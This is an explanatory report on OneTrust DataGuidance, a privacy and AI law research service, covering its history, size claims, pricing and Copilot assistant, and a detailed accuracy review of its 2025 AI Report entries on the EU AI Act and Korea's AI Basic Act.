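# OneTrust DataGuidance, a research service on privacy and AI law

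## What DataGuidance is, where it came from and who uses it

OneTrust DataGuidance is an online research service that tracks privacy, data security and artificial intelligence law around the world. Companies subscribe to it, and its users are mostly the lawyers, privacy officers and risk managers who make sure an organisation follows the law. A London publisher launched the service in 2007. Since March 2019 it has belonged to OneTrust, an Atlanta company that sells software for managing privacy, risk and the use of AI.

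A retailer with customers in Brazil, Germany and California has to know what the law in each place requires, whether any requirements changed last month, and how far one company policy can satisfy them all. It could pay a law firm in each place or have its own staff read the regulators' websites. A regulatory research service does that reading once and sells the result to many clients. OneTrust DataGuidance's *Global Privacy Compliance Solutions* describes a service made up of daily alerts, legal summaries by practitioners, comparisons across jurisdictions, and reference tables on narrower points, such as how long a company must or may keep a given kind of record. OneTrust (2024) put the number of regulatory updates at nearly 4,000 a year, or about 16 every working day, and listed lower spending on outside counsel among the reasons to subscribe.

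That saving is limited, because a summary of Brazilian law is the same for every reader. A lawyer in São Paulo can work out how the law applies to one retailer's loyalty scheme, and is responsible for the advice. DataGuidance has come closest to this with Ask an Analyst, which lets subscribers send questions to its in-house team, but OneTrust contracts as a software supplier. According to its overview of its general terms, OneTrust warrants that its cloud services will match their user guide, and caps its liability, with some exceptions, at a customer's fees for the preceding year. The service can replace a law firm's work of finding and reading the rules, but a lawyer is still needed to apply them to a hard case.

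### From newsletter to database

DataGuidance's founder, Lindsey Greig, was a former labour reporter who had launched *The Lawyer*, a weekly for the British legal profession, in 1985. According to The Independent's *Lindsey Greig* (2015), an obituary by a friend, Greig started Cecile Park, the publishing company behind DataGuidance, in 1999. Its first title was a journal on the law of online commerce. A monthly newsletter, *Data Protection Law & Policy*, followed in 2004 and DataGuidance in 2007. DataGuidance is a database, so subscribers can look up a country's current rules as well as read about changes. By 2015 the service had more than 250 outside experts, and its subscribers included American Express, BP, Deutsche Bank and Dyson.

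Cecile Park also ran conferences. In a listing on the events site Upcoming, *6th Annual European Data Protection Intensive* (2011), DataGuidance advertised a day of presentations and a day of consultations with lawyers from every EU member state, planned for May 2012. Such an event let the publisher meet the local lawyers it needed as contributors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, seems to have taken over the event within months of that listing, since the law firm Hunton & Williams described the April 2012 event in London as "now hosted by" the IAPP. The IAPP still runs it as the UK Intensive and has paired the next one, in London in April 2027, with a conference on AI governance.

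Greig died in April 2015. David Longford had taken over as DataGuidance's chief executive a month earlier, as the IAPP (2015) reported in its own obituary. (A later IAPP article has the founder as "Lindsay Grieg". Since the IAPP's obituary and OneTrust both use "Lindsey Greig", the variant looks like a slip.)

### The sale to OneTrust

OneTrust (2019) announced the purchase on 11 March 2019, two days before that year's Intensive, where both companies had stands. Quercus, which advised the sellers, lists the price as undisclosed and names the seller as Cecile Park Publishing Limited, trading as DataGuidance. DataGuidance had once been a division of the publisher.

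Kabir Barday had founded OneTrust three years earlier, in 2016, when companies were preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its software helped them keep the records that such laws require. Software of this kind needs legal content. For example, someone has to interpret Malaysian law correctly to write a questionnaire that checks a company's compliance there, and revise the questionnaire when the law changes. DataGuidance had already categorised hundreds of laws, and Barday said this structure was why OneTrust could build the research into its products. Jedidiah Bracy interviewed both chief executives for the IAPP in *OneTrust acquires DataGuidance*. He wrote that a company opening an office in a new jurisdiction would look up its obligations in DataGuidance, then use OneTrust's benchmarking tools to find where it fell short. Barday also told Bracy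 that the deal would significantly enlarge OneTrust's customer base.

DataGuidance gained engineers and a sales force. Quercus expected faster sales growth and expansion into new regions, and Longford spoke of add-ons that the research team could not have built alone. Barday promised to take the content "to the masses at a much more amortized price" by spreading the cost of the research over many more buyers.

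DataGuidance is now a research desk inside a much larger software business. By its own count, OneTrust has grown from 2,500 customers in 2019 to more than 14,000 in 2024. AdExchanger's *Winning In The Privacy Biz; Monopoly Money* (2025) put its revenue at about half a billion dollars in the year to July 2025, with growth slowing. It also cited The Information's *OneTrust, Privacy Startup Last Valued at $4.5 Billion, Discusses Private Equity Sale*, which reported that the company was exploring a sale or a stock market listing. In February 2026 OneTrust (2026) announced that John Heyman, who had taken two earlier technology companies public, was replacing Barday as chief executive. Barday kept a seat on the board. The company now presents itself as a platform for governing AI. Its newest features include tools for keeping an inventory of a company's AI models and agents, according to IT Business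 Net's *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows* (2026).

### How large the service is

Every figure for the size of DataGuidance since 2019 comes from OneTrust, usually in a press release or on a sales page. Two of those pages, DataGuidance's product page and OneTrust's *Regulatory Change Management*, are undated but clearly fall between the dated ones.

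| Date | Outside contributors | In-house researchers | Jurisdictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | over 250 | not given | 218 | The Independent |
| March 2019 | 500 | over 15 | 300 | OneTrust |
| Undated | over 800 | 40 | not given | OneTrust DataGuidance |
| Undated, probably later | over 1,500 | over 40 | over 300 | OneTrust |
| October 2024 | 1,700 or 2,000 | not given | over 300 | OneTrust |

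The number of contributing lawyers more than tripled in five and a half years, while the number of jurisdictions they covered hardly changed. The library also grew, but it is hard to tell by how much because OneTrust counted different things each time: over ten thousand "templates, guidance, case law and resources" in 2019 and more than 25,000 "articles, insights, and guidance notes" in 2024.

The in-house team probably matters more than the contributors to readers who depend on the daily alerts, because its analysts do the daily monitoring. If the team still had about 40 members in 2024, each analyst had seven or eight jurisdictions to watch and about two updates a week to produce. The team may have been smaller by then, since OneTrust laid off about a quarter of its workforce in June 2022, and its 2024 release has no headcount for the research team.

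The contributors are lawyers in private practice. In a data sheet, OneTrust DataGuidance offers law firms "long-term exposure" through guidance notes, which are structured summaries of one jurisdiction's law on one subject, and signed analyses called Insight articles. It says working with DataGuidance carries no financial obligation. A firm that writes the note on its own country gets its name in front of potential clients abroad, which helps explain how a service with a few dozen researchers can draw on well over a thousand lawyers.

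Some of OneTrust's numbers contradict each other. In its October 2024 release, OneTrust cites "over 1,700 legal professionals" in one paragraph and "2,000 external expert partners" in another. The larger group may include people who are not lawyers, but OneTrust does not explain the difference. The 1,700 figure is safer because the product page also uses it. On the day of the acquisition, the press release listed 2,500 customers and over 20 researchers for the combined company, while Barday told Bracy it had 3,000 and 30. OneTrust also credited DataGuidance with "20 years of operations" in 2019 but "nearly two decades" in 2024, probably because the first count starts from the founding of Cecile Park in 1999 and the second from the launch of DataGuidance in 2007. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the legal research itself, but the size figures are marketing numbers and should be read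 as orders of magnitude.

DataGuidance can claim to cover more than 300 jurisdictions, in a world of about 200 countries, because a jurisdiction is any territory with its own law on the matter, and many countries contain several. The 2015 obituary gave separate figures of 162 countries and 218 jurisdictions. A sample chart in OneTrust's *Stay Ahead of Global Privacy Regulations* lists Alberta, a Canadian province with its own privacy law, alongside Algeria and Angola. The world's countries, the 50 American states and Canada's 13 provinces and territories already add up to about 260, before counting places such as Hong Kong and Jersey or a bloc such as the EU. The number therefore measures how finely DataGuidance divides the map, not how much information it has on each place.

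### Who uses it

In the 2024 release, OneTrust claimed "more than 70,000 users" for DataGuidance. Users are individual people, whereas a subscriber is normally an organisation, whose subscription may cover a single privacy officer or a department of fifty. OneTrust's 14,000 customers are the organisations that buy any of its products. Many of them may never have opened DataGuidance, since AdExchanger attributes much of OneTrust's early growth to Google's account executives, who recommended it to website publishers that needed software for asking visitors' consent to tracking. Dividing 70,000 by 14,000 to get five users per customer would therefore be meaningless. It is unclear whether the 70,000 includes people on free trials.

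OneTrust does not seem to have updated its figure of 70,000 users, so anyone quoting it should include the year. The product page repeats the 2024 figures for contributors and articles but gives no number of users. The February 2026 announcement describes only OneTrust's clients as a whole, "thousands of companies" that include more than half of the Fortune 500.

Air Canada is one of a few users known by name. Anthony Hémond, its privacy counsel, told OneTrust that the airline's team values "an organized and structured database" because there are so many privacy laws and they change so fast. Airlines are well suited to the service because they collect passport and payment details from people in dozens of countries. A summary of OneTrust's case study, *Air Canada achieves stronger global privacy compliance with OneTrust DataGuidance*, adds that the team gets daily email alerts and automated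 translations of local guidance, and that it uses the service for legal review under Canadian, European and Californian law. The service's readers and contributors come from the same profession, and people move between the two roles. OneTrust DataGuidance's *Support Centre* lists an Insight article on Quebec's new privacy and cybersecurity rules that Hémond co-wrote while at the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais.

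Another documented user is W. L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex fabric. According to OneTrust, Gore uses DataGuidance to keep up with privacy law in Japan, Europe and the United States, and combines it with OneTrust's software for mapping data and checking suppliers so that all of this work is in one system. Although both accounts are good evidence that these companies use the service and for what, they are advertisements and therefore poor evidence of its accuracy.

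### How OneTrust sells it

OneTrust now promotes Gore's arrangement, in which one supplier provides both research and software. It describes DataGuidance as "all included as part of" Privacy Automation, its package for running a company's privacy programme. OneTrust's pricing page lists two editions of the package, both of which include DataGuidance. Both editions help a company record the personal data it holds, assess privacy risks and vet suppliers, and the larger one also handles people's requests to see or delete their data. The price depends on the number of users and the size of the inventory of data systems, and buyers have to ask for a quote. OneTrust sells a separate AI Governance package but does not list DataGuidance among that package's main features, so a company that wants the research on AI law would ordinarily get it through the privacy package.

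Buying the research on its own used to be simple, at least for small firms. In the spring of 2024, OneTrust's *The Privacy & Security Platform for Growing Businesses*, an online shop for businesses of up to 500 employees, offered DataGuidance alone at a first listed price of $200 a month for one user, or $2,000 for unlimited users. The first month was free, and a single-user subscription included over 200 templates and one question to an analyst. At that price, a small company could have had a year's access for one user for $2,400, which gives some support to Barday's promise to bring the content to the masses.

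It is unclear whether DataGuidance is still available as a stand-alone subscription. OneTrust's pricing page has no separate package for it. The reseller SoftwareOne's *DataGuidance* lists it as a separate product but gives no price. The benefits listed there include automated data mapping and risk assessments, which belong to the larger package, so the listing may reuse OneTrust's text for the bundle. A company that wants only the research would have to ask whether it is sold separately. The terms are worth checking before signing, because the small-business shop let customers cancel at any time, but OneTrust's general terms hold them to the full length of the subscription.

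## How DataGuidance tracks and compares AI laws

DataGuidance publishes seven main kinds of content, which differ in who writes them and how quickly they go out of date. A news item reports one event, such as a vote in a parliament. A tracker is a regularly updated list of laws and bills with their status and dates. Guidance notes and Insight articles are the legal summaries and analyses described earlier. A comparison chart is a table comparing several jurisdictions' rules on the same question. A report surveys a whole subject at one point in time, and a magazine carries articles and interviews for people who work in privacy.

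| Content | Question it answers | Who writes it | How often it changes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item | What has just happened? | In-house analysts | New items as events happen | Subscription or trial |
| Tracker | Where does each law or bill stand? | Not stated, probably in-house analysts | As laws and bills move | Subscription or trial |
| Guidance note | What does the law here require? | Outside lawyers | No public schedule | Subscription or trial |
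| Insight article | What does this mean in practice? | Mostly outside lawyers | New articles most weeks | Abstracts are public |
| Comparison chart | How do the rules differ between places? | Not stated | No public schedule | Subscription or trial |
| Report | What does the whole field look like? | In-house analysts | New editions from time to time | Some are public |
| Magazine | What are practitioners thinking about? | Mostly outside practitioners | Every two months | At least one issue is public |

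The analysts who write the news and reports are not necessarily lawyers. OneTrust's *Privacy Analyst*, a 2025 job advertisement for the Madrid office, lists five years' experience and an advanced degree as qualifications, but the degree can be in politics or the humanities. Another advertisement, OneTrust's *Senior Manager, Privacy Research*, is for a manager responsible for the accuracy of what the analysts write.

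According to *Contributor Community*, OneTrust DataGuidance's data sheet for law firms, contributors write each guidance note from a detailed template, which makes it easier to compare notes from different countries. For Insight articles, contributors choose a topic with DataGuidance's staff. The staff run "House Style checks" on both the notes and the articles. The data sheet doesn't mention a second lawyer who reviews the substance, so a guidance note is probably about as reliable as the firm that wrote it.

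Insight articles vary more. In late 2024, one public OneTrust DataGuidance page had abstracts for 12 of them. Outside authors wrote 11, and half of the 12 were mainly about AI. The other article was an in-house overview of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Bill, with comments from two outside lawyers. Its abstract gives 3 October 2024 as the date the bill entered the House of Lords, but the government introduced it on 23 October. An error like that is harmless in an overview but would matter more in a tracker, which readers often consult for the date.

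OneTrust publishes the magazine, but its editor comes from outside the company. The March issue of OneTrust DataGuidance's *Data Protection Leader* (2025) lists Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, as editor and OneTrust employees as the editorial staff. Two of its eight pieces are about AI. One is a guide to building a joint privacy and AI compliance programme, and the other is a round-up of AI regulation worldwide. Sean Musch and Charles Kerrigan, who wrote the round-up, had written an Insight article on an AI standard a few months earlier, so the magazine and the Insight series share at least two writers. In his editorial, Ustaran argues for "regulatory pragmatism" at a time when the United States is deregulating, the kind of opinion that has no obvious place in a guidance note.

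Most of the service is closed to non-subscribers. On an older product page, OneTrust DataGuidance offers a free trial for access to its alerts, trackers, legal summaries and comparisons. It tells law firms that Insight articles are "freely and easily shareable", which suggests that authors can pass them on to clients who don't subscribe. Non-subscribers cannot see the AI Tracker, so they cannot count the laws in it or time its updates.

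### One law's path through the service

The European Parliament adopted the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 13 March 2024. DataGuidance's publicly visible coverage of the vote shows some of the steps by which news of an event reaches subscribers, but several intermediate steps are undocumented.

1. An analyst spots the vote. OneTrust does not disclose which official sources its analysts read. The work seems to be split by region, since OneTrust's *Principal Privacy Analyst*, an advertisement for a job in Atlanta, gives the post a "primary focus on the Americas".
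2. DataGuidance publishes a news item. This step is documented: a later abstract from OneTrust DataGuidance refers readers to its news article on the vote as well as to the Parliament's press release.
3. An email alert goes out. Subscribers following the EU or AI would presumably have received one, but there is no public record of it.
4. Someone updates the tracker. This step is undocumented, and in March 2024 there may have been no AI Tracker to update. On its product page that June, OneTrust named trackers for the GDPR, for California's privacy law and for US state and federal law, but none for AI.
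5. An outside lawyer explains the law. That spring Valentino Halim, of the German firm Oppenhoff & Partner, wrote an Insight article on the Act's scope and main obligations.
6. Someone revises the guidance note. DataGuidance tells law firms how to submit a new note, but not who decides that an old one needs changing, or whether the original firm has to do it.
7. Someone changes the comparison chart. OneTrust does not explain whether its staff fill in the charts from the guidance notes or from the laws themselves.

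The sixth step matters most to a subscriber. A guidance note can be two years old and still be the first result in a search, so a careful reader would check its date and then look for later news.

According to the Atlanta advertisement, the analyst also has to identify how each development affects OneTrust's other products as well as DataGuidance, a step that subscribers don't see. A change in the law can therefore alter the questionnaires in a client's OneTrust software even if nobody at the client has read the news item.

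### The October 2024 redesign

Until 2024, subscribers compared laws by opening one of just over 20 charts, each on a topic such as employment or breach notification, and choosing jurisdictions. In October 2024, OneTrust announced a complete redesign. The redesign grouped the AI Tracker, the US Law Tracker and an Enforcement Dashboard into "collections" that users can open with one click. The AI Tracker selects laws by subject and the US Law Tracker selects them by country, so a Colorado AI law could appear in both.

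The redesign also introduced personal feeds. Users list jurisdictions and topics in a profile, and the home page shows them matching news, Insight articles and guidance notes. This should make the volume of updates easier to manage, but a company that forgot to add Vietnam, for example, would not learn from its feed that Vietnam had passed a law covering AI.

OneTrust promised side-by-side comparisons across "any number" of the jurisdictions it covers. Its examples were how long companies must keep records, people's rights over their data, transfers abroad, cookies and rules on where data must stay, but not AI. By August 2026 its product page did include AI, but it grouped "comparison charts and trackers" together, so it is unclear whether AI has its own chart or only the tracker.

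DataGuidance has also published articles comparing AI laws. One of the late-2024 Insight articles, by three authors at the Canadian law firm Fasken, compares Canada's proposed AI law with the EU AI Act on definitions, use of data, requirements for AI systems and penalties. An article can explain why two similar-looking rules work differently, which is hard to do in a table cell, but a chart is better for a company that operates in 30 countries and wants to know which five need the most attention.

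OneTrust's *AI Report* (2025), the public survey of AI law that DataGuidance produces, uses the same headings for every text, which makes the texts quick to compare but can make voluntary guidance look like law. For example, the report describes the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, as voluntary. Yet under the heading "Obligations", it credits the framework with a "prescriptive approach" to documentation, similar to that of the EU AI Act, which is legally binding.

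OneTrust planned to release the new features in stages through early 2025, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *OneTrust Adds AI-Powered Copilot to DataGuidance* (2024). Around the same time, OneTrust added a live dashboard of AI laws to its separate AI Governance product, according to Help Net Security's *OneTrust empowers organizations to govern data and AI without slowing down innovation*. It is unclear from that article whether the dashboard and the AI Tracker share data.

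### The Copilot

OneTrust Copilot is a chat assistant that answers questions about regulation and summarises news and Insight articles. OneTrust was already advertising it in June 2024, a few months before making it the main feature of the redesign. The 2026 product page describes it as a way to research the whole library. The page no longer mentions Ask an Analyst, a service through which OneTrust promised in 2024 to reply within 48 hours. Subscribers who value that service may want to ask whether it still exists.

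The Copilot's main change in 2025 was its expansion beyond DataGuidance. In April OneTrust (2025) announced that the assistant would become available across its platform, drawing on DataGuidance, OneTrust's product help pages and "program data". Channel Insider's *OneTrust Exec on Agentic AI Solutions for Privacy Teams* calls this last source "tenant data", meaning the records in the client's own account. A privacy officer could then ask the same assistant what a Texas law requires and how their own company's privacy programme is doing. OneTrust's *Evolving Privacy Programs With AI* (2026), published in March, announced Copilot Analytics, which answers questions about a client's risk assessments and AI inventory. The announcement lists no change to DataGuidance.

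OneTrust does not appear to have published any measure of the Copilot's accuracy. It calls the Copilot's regulatory information "trusted", and its sales page calls DataGuidance "accurate", but it gives no error rate or set of test questions with either claim. Its announcements also don't identify the language model behind the assistant or explain whether each answer links to the passage it relies on. An assistant that works from an edited library should make up less than one that relies only on its model's training. It can still pick the wrong guidance note, miss an exception or repeat a deadline that a legislature has since moved. For important questions, a subscriber should check the underlying note and then the law.

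OneTrust also wants AI to help produce the library. In its advertisement for the Atlanta analyst, it asks for someone comfortable with AI tools that "support scalable content production", and in the one for the senior manager, it asks for experience coaching others on prompting. These advertisements show what OneTrust is aiming for, but not how much of its content AI has drafted. If analysts do use AI for first drafts, the Copilot will sometimes summarise text that another model helped to write, which makes the human check between the two steps more important.

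### From the first AI report to the 2025 edition

DataGuidance started covering AI as an extension of privacy. Its page *Artificial Intelligence* introduces its first report on AI principles, laws and frameworks as the latest addition to a range of privacy resources, and states that "existing AI regulation is limited". The page is undated but must come from 2023 or early 2024, because it mentions NIST's framework of January 2023 and treats the EU AI Act as a draft. China then had three AI laws, while the EU, Canada, the United States and Brazil were discussing drafts. Businesses elsewhere mostly had voluntary frameworks to follow.

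The 2025 edition has 40 entries in three parts: existing legislation, draft legislation and frameworks. Sixteen of the entries are enacted laws, four of them Chinese. The edition came out between August and 21 October 2025, since it describes as in force some EU rules that took effect in August, and OneTrust held a webinar on it on 21 October. The regions below are the ones the edition uses.

| Region | Enacted laws | Drafts | Frameworks | Total |
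|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Asia Pacific | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| EU, including the UK | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| International | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Latin America | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle East | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 13 | 40 |

One of the two entries listed under the Middle East is Singapore's, which is plainly a mistake. Correcting it would bring Asia Pacific to 12. The entries also differ greatly in length and scope. The EU AI Act gets about five pages and Greece's law on emerging technologies about one, while a single entry covers all the ISO/IEC standards. Most of the frameworks are voluntary, but the Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it.

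OneTrust calls the report "non-exhaustive" and gives five criteria for choosing what went in. It gave priority to texts that:

- national or international authorities have formally enacted or adopted;
- create binding obligations or enforceable standards;
- address core risks, such as algorithmic discrimination, synthetic content, biometric data and automated decisions;
- clearly define AI systems and the roles of those involved, such as developer and deployer;
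- have influence abroad or fit with other legal regimes.

An entry doesn't have to meet all of these preferences. The 11 drafts don't meet the first, and a voluntary framework doesn't meet the second. Six of the 16 enacted laws come from American states or New York City, which are neither national nor international authorities. OneTrust says it included drafts and voluntary frameworks where they show an important policy direction or are likely to shape later rules. This is sensible, since a compliance team needs advance warning, but it leaves a lot to the editors' judgement.

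A report also goes out of date. The 2025 edition lists New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, as a draft, but the governor signed it that December. A subscriber would expect the AI Tracker to show the change. Readers without a subscription have to rely on later free material, such as *Navigating the Next Phase of the EU AI Act*, a guide by OneTrust's Kateifides (2026) that covers amendments to the Act that came too late for the report.

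## What its guidance says about the EU AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Report's entries on the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act are a good test of DataGuidance's accuracy because anyone can read them and compare them with the laws. Both laws cover AI across the whole economy, and OneTrust describes Korea's as the second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. In-house analysts wrote the entries, though, so the outside lawyers' guidance notes could be more or less accurate.

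### The two laws side by side

OneTrust uses roughly the same headings for both laws, so one table can cover both. The table repeats the AI Report's statements, including some that are wrong.

| | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reach abroad | Foreign providers that sell into the EU or whose systems' output is used there | Acts abroad that affect Korea's market or users |
| Definition of AI | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Electronic replication of human intellectual functions |
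| Who carries the duties | Mainly providers and deployers | "AI business operators", who develop AI or offer products built on it |
| Classes | Unacceptable, high, and minimal or low risk | High-impact AI and "GPAI" |
| Main duties for high-risk or high-impact AI | Quality management, documentation, conformity assessment, logs, incident reports | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human supervision, documentation |
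| Large models | Documentation, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Risk management above a computing threshold, to be set by decree |
| Regulator | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | Minister of Science and ICT |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | KRW 30 million (about $21,560) |

The EU's highest fine is well over a thousand times Korea's, and the gap is wider for large companies. The cap is the higher of the two EU figures, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million for a banned practice. The AI Report omits the words "whichever is higher" and the rule that the cap for small and medium-sized businesses is the lower figure. Both points are in *The EU AI Act*, a longer guide that OneTrust published in July 2024.

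The size of the fines is a poor guide to which law a company must deal with first. Software that screens job applicants can fall under the heavier duties in both places. The EU lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Korea's high-impact areas include hiring and loan decisions, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Korean duties took effect on 22 January 2026, while the EU duties for such software will not apply until December 2027.

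The row on who carries the duties needs the most care. The law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), warns that the Korean roles don't correspond to the EU AI Act's "provider" and "deployer". A retailer that buys a screening tool and uses it on its own applicants is a deployer under the EU Act. Korea's nearest category, according to Cooley, is businesses that provide products or services incorporating AI, so a retailer that only uses the tool in-house doesn't obviously belong in it. English translations can hide this difference, since the Korean law firm Shin & Kim translates one of the roles as "AI deployer". A company can also hold several Korean roles at once. In Shin & Kim's example, a business that develops its own generative AI and offers loan screening is a developer, a deployer, a generative AI provider and a high-impact AI provider.

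The row on duties is also misleading, because OneTrust lists risk management and human oversight for Korea but not for the EU. The EU AI Act requires both for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 and 14, and OneTrust's own 2024 guide explains them at length. The entries differ because the analysts chose different duties to mention for each law, but a reader comparing them could wrongly conclude that Korea is stricter on these points.

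### When the EU's high-risk duties apply

The AI Report's most serious error is the date it gives for the obligations on high-risk systems. OneTrust wrote that they would apply from 2 August 2027, without distinguishing between kinds of system.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or school admissions. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The Act's original wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, applied the Act from 2 August 2026 and delayed only Article 6(1), the rule on products, and its corresponding obligations until 2 August 2027. The duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III were therefore due a year earlier than OneTrust told its readers.

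When the report came out, that earlier deadline was less than a year away. A supplier of recruitment software that relied on the report would have thought it had nearly two years to prepare, and might reasonably have delayed the slow work of documenting its system and setting up quality management.

The EU has since moved both dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, the high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but were delayed because technical standards were late and some member states were slow to set up their authorities.

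| Kind of high-risk system | Date in the AI Report | Date in law at the time | Date in law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Because the amendments delayed those duties, a company that had followed the AI Report would, by luck, now be early instead of a year late.

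If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of an AI system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of that system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

OneTrust's EU entry dates from August 2025, before the Omnibus, so several other statements in it are also out of date. The European Union has added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, subject to detailed conditions, which has applied since 2 December 2026. That was also the deadline for older generative systems to start marking their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The duty to train staff in AI, which the AI Report mentions in passing, is now softer. Companies have to take measures to support their staff's AI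 literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The lower cap on fines now also applies to companies slightly too big to count as medium-sized, except when the fine is for a banned practice.

OneTrust had already made the mistake about the date in its July 2024 guide, where it wrote that the high-risk obligations would apply 36 months after the Act entered into force, which comes to August 2027. The guide and the report also share a nearly identical sentence about the authorities that each member state must appoint, so the analysts may well have copied text from one to the other.

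### Other problems in the EU entry

The AI Report also confuses two groups of large models. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks. OneTrust states that a model qualifies as GPAI if the computing used to train it passes a threshold, or if the Commission designates it. Article 51 of the Act uses those tests for a narrower group, GPAI models with "systemic risk", and sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The Act's definition of a GPAI model, which the 2024 guide reproduces, is based on how general the model's abilities are and includes no computing threshold.

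A developer whose model falls below the threshold could take the AI Report to mean that none of the GPAI rules apply. But since August 2025, such a developer has had to keep technical documentation and share information with businesses that build on its model, with some exceptions for open-source models. The entry later lists extra requirements for models with systemic risk, so an attentive reader might notice a problem.

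The gaps in OneTrust's account of the uses the Act bans or treats as high-risk matter more to ordinary companies. OneTrust names four kinds of banned practice, while its 2024 guide lists eight. One of the missing four is inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The AI Report mentions emotion recognition only as an example of high-risk AI. An employer would conclude that, with the right paperwork, it could monitor call-centre staff for signs of frustration, when the practice has been illegal since February 2025.

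The report also gives "profiling of natural persons" as an example of a high-risk use, but profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. A shop can recommend products based on a customer's past purchases without running a high-risk system. A system with a use listed in Annex III can normally avoid high-risk status if it does only a minor task, but not if it profiles people. The examples also omit recruitment and education, two of the areas where compliance professionals are most likely to encounter the Act.

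The entry's account of who the EU AI Act covers outside the EU includes foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU, but omits foreign deployers in the same position. A New York firm that uses someone else's AI to assess job applicants for a client in Paris might therefore not realize that the Act applies to it.

Some smaller errors suggest hasty editing. OneTrust lists Norway, which is not in the EU, among the member states drafting laws to implement the Act, and it calls the EU's collection of AI literacy practices "AI Literary Practices". In places it still says that the Act "proposes" a definition or that providers "would be required" to do something. DataGuidance's first AI report treated the Act as a draft, and these sentences are probably left over from that period.

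### The Korea entry

OneTrust gets one definition and one verb wrong, but its Korean definitions of AI and of an AI system are correct apart from small differences in translation. Its list of duties for high-impact AI also closely matches the one in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters.

According to the AI Report, Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes high-impact AI from GPAI, which it defines as models that produce text, sound, images and video by mimicking the structure and characteristics of input data. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* and Shin & Kim both show that this is the Act's definition of generative AI. OneTrust correctly uses "generative AI" elsewhere in the same entry but never defines it, and does not use "GPAI" again.

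The mix-up could lead a company to consult the wrong part of its EU compliance work. The EU's rules on GPAI mostly require developers to document their models. Korea's rules on generative AI require businesses to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces. The closest EU equivalent is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which sets transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes whether or not they use a general-purpose model. A small company whose tool only generates product photographs would have little reason to read a rule about GPAI, but the Korean labelling duty could well apply to it.

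OneTrust also writes that operators "must assess" how high-impact AI might affect basic human rights before they deploy it. Korea's Act is weaker than that. Shin & Kim's article-by-article summary says Article 35 requires operators to "endeavor" to make the assessment, and Cooley also describes a duty to make efforts. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had not tried. Skipping the assessment is also missing from the AI Report's own list of failures that lead to fines, which are not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative in Korea, and not obeying an order to stop or correct something. The EU AI Act does require some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights, so OneTrust's wording makes the two laws look more alike than they are.

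The entry also describes high-impact AI as AI in "critical sectors" without naming any. In CSET's translation, the Korean act lists ten areas, including drinking water, nuclear safety, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren, and lets the government add more by decree. Without the list, a bank would have to guess whether its credit model counted as high-impact.

OneTrust calls the Minister of Science and ICT the central supervisory authority, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says there is no single primary supervisor, although the minister has an overall role. The AI Report's version is a fair simplification, since the ministry investigates and issues the orders.

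Much of what the entry leaves vague was still undecided in August 2025. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the Act gave little detail on which companies in the supply chain each duty covered. The Act left much of that to a presidential decree, which took effect with it on 22 January 2026. The decree set the computing threshold for large models at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The International Trade Administration lists two further criteria for the extra safety duties, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, so a model that meets only the computing threshold may not be subject to those duties.

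The decree also specifies which foreign companies without an office in Korea need a local representative. A company needs one if it passes any of these thresholds:

- total revenue of KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

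A company may also need one if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something.

The duties in Korea's AI Basic Act already apply, but the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and the Act's small fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. If the pause lasts only a year, regular enforcement could begin in late January 2027.

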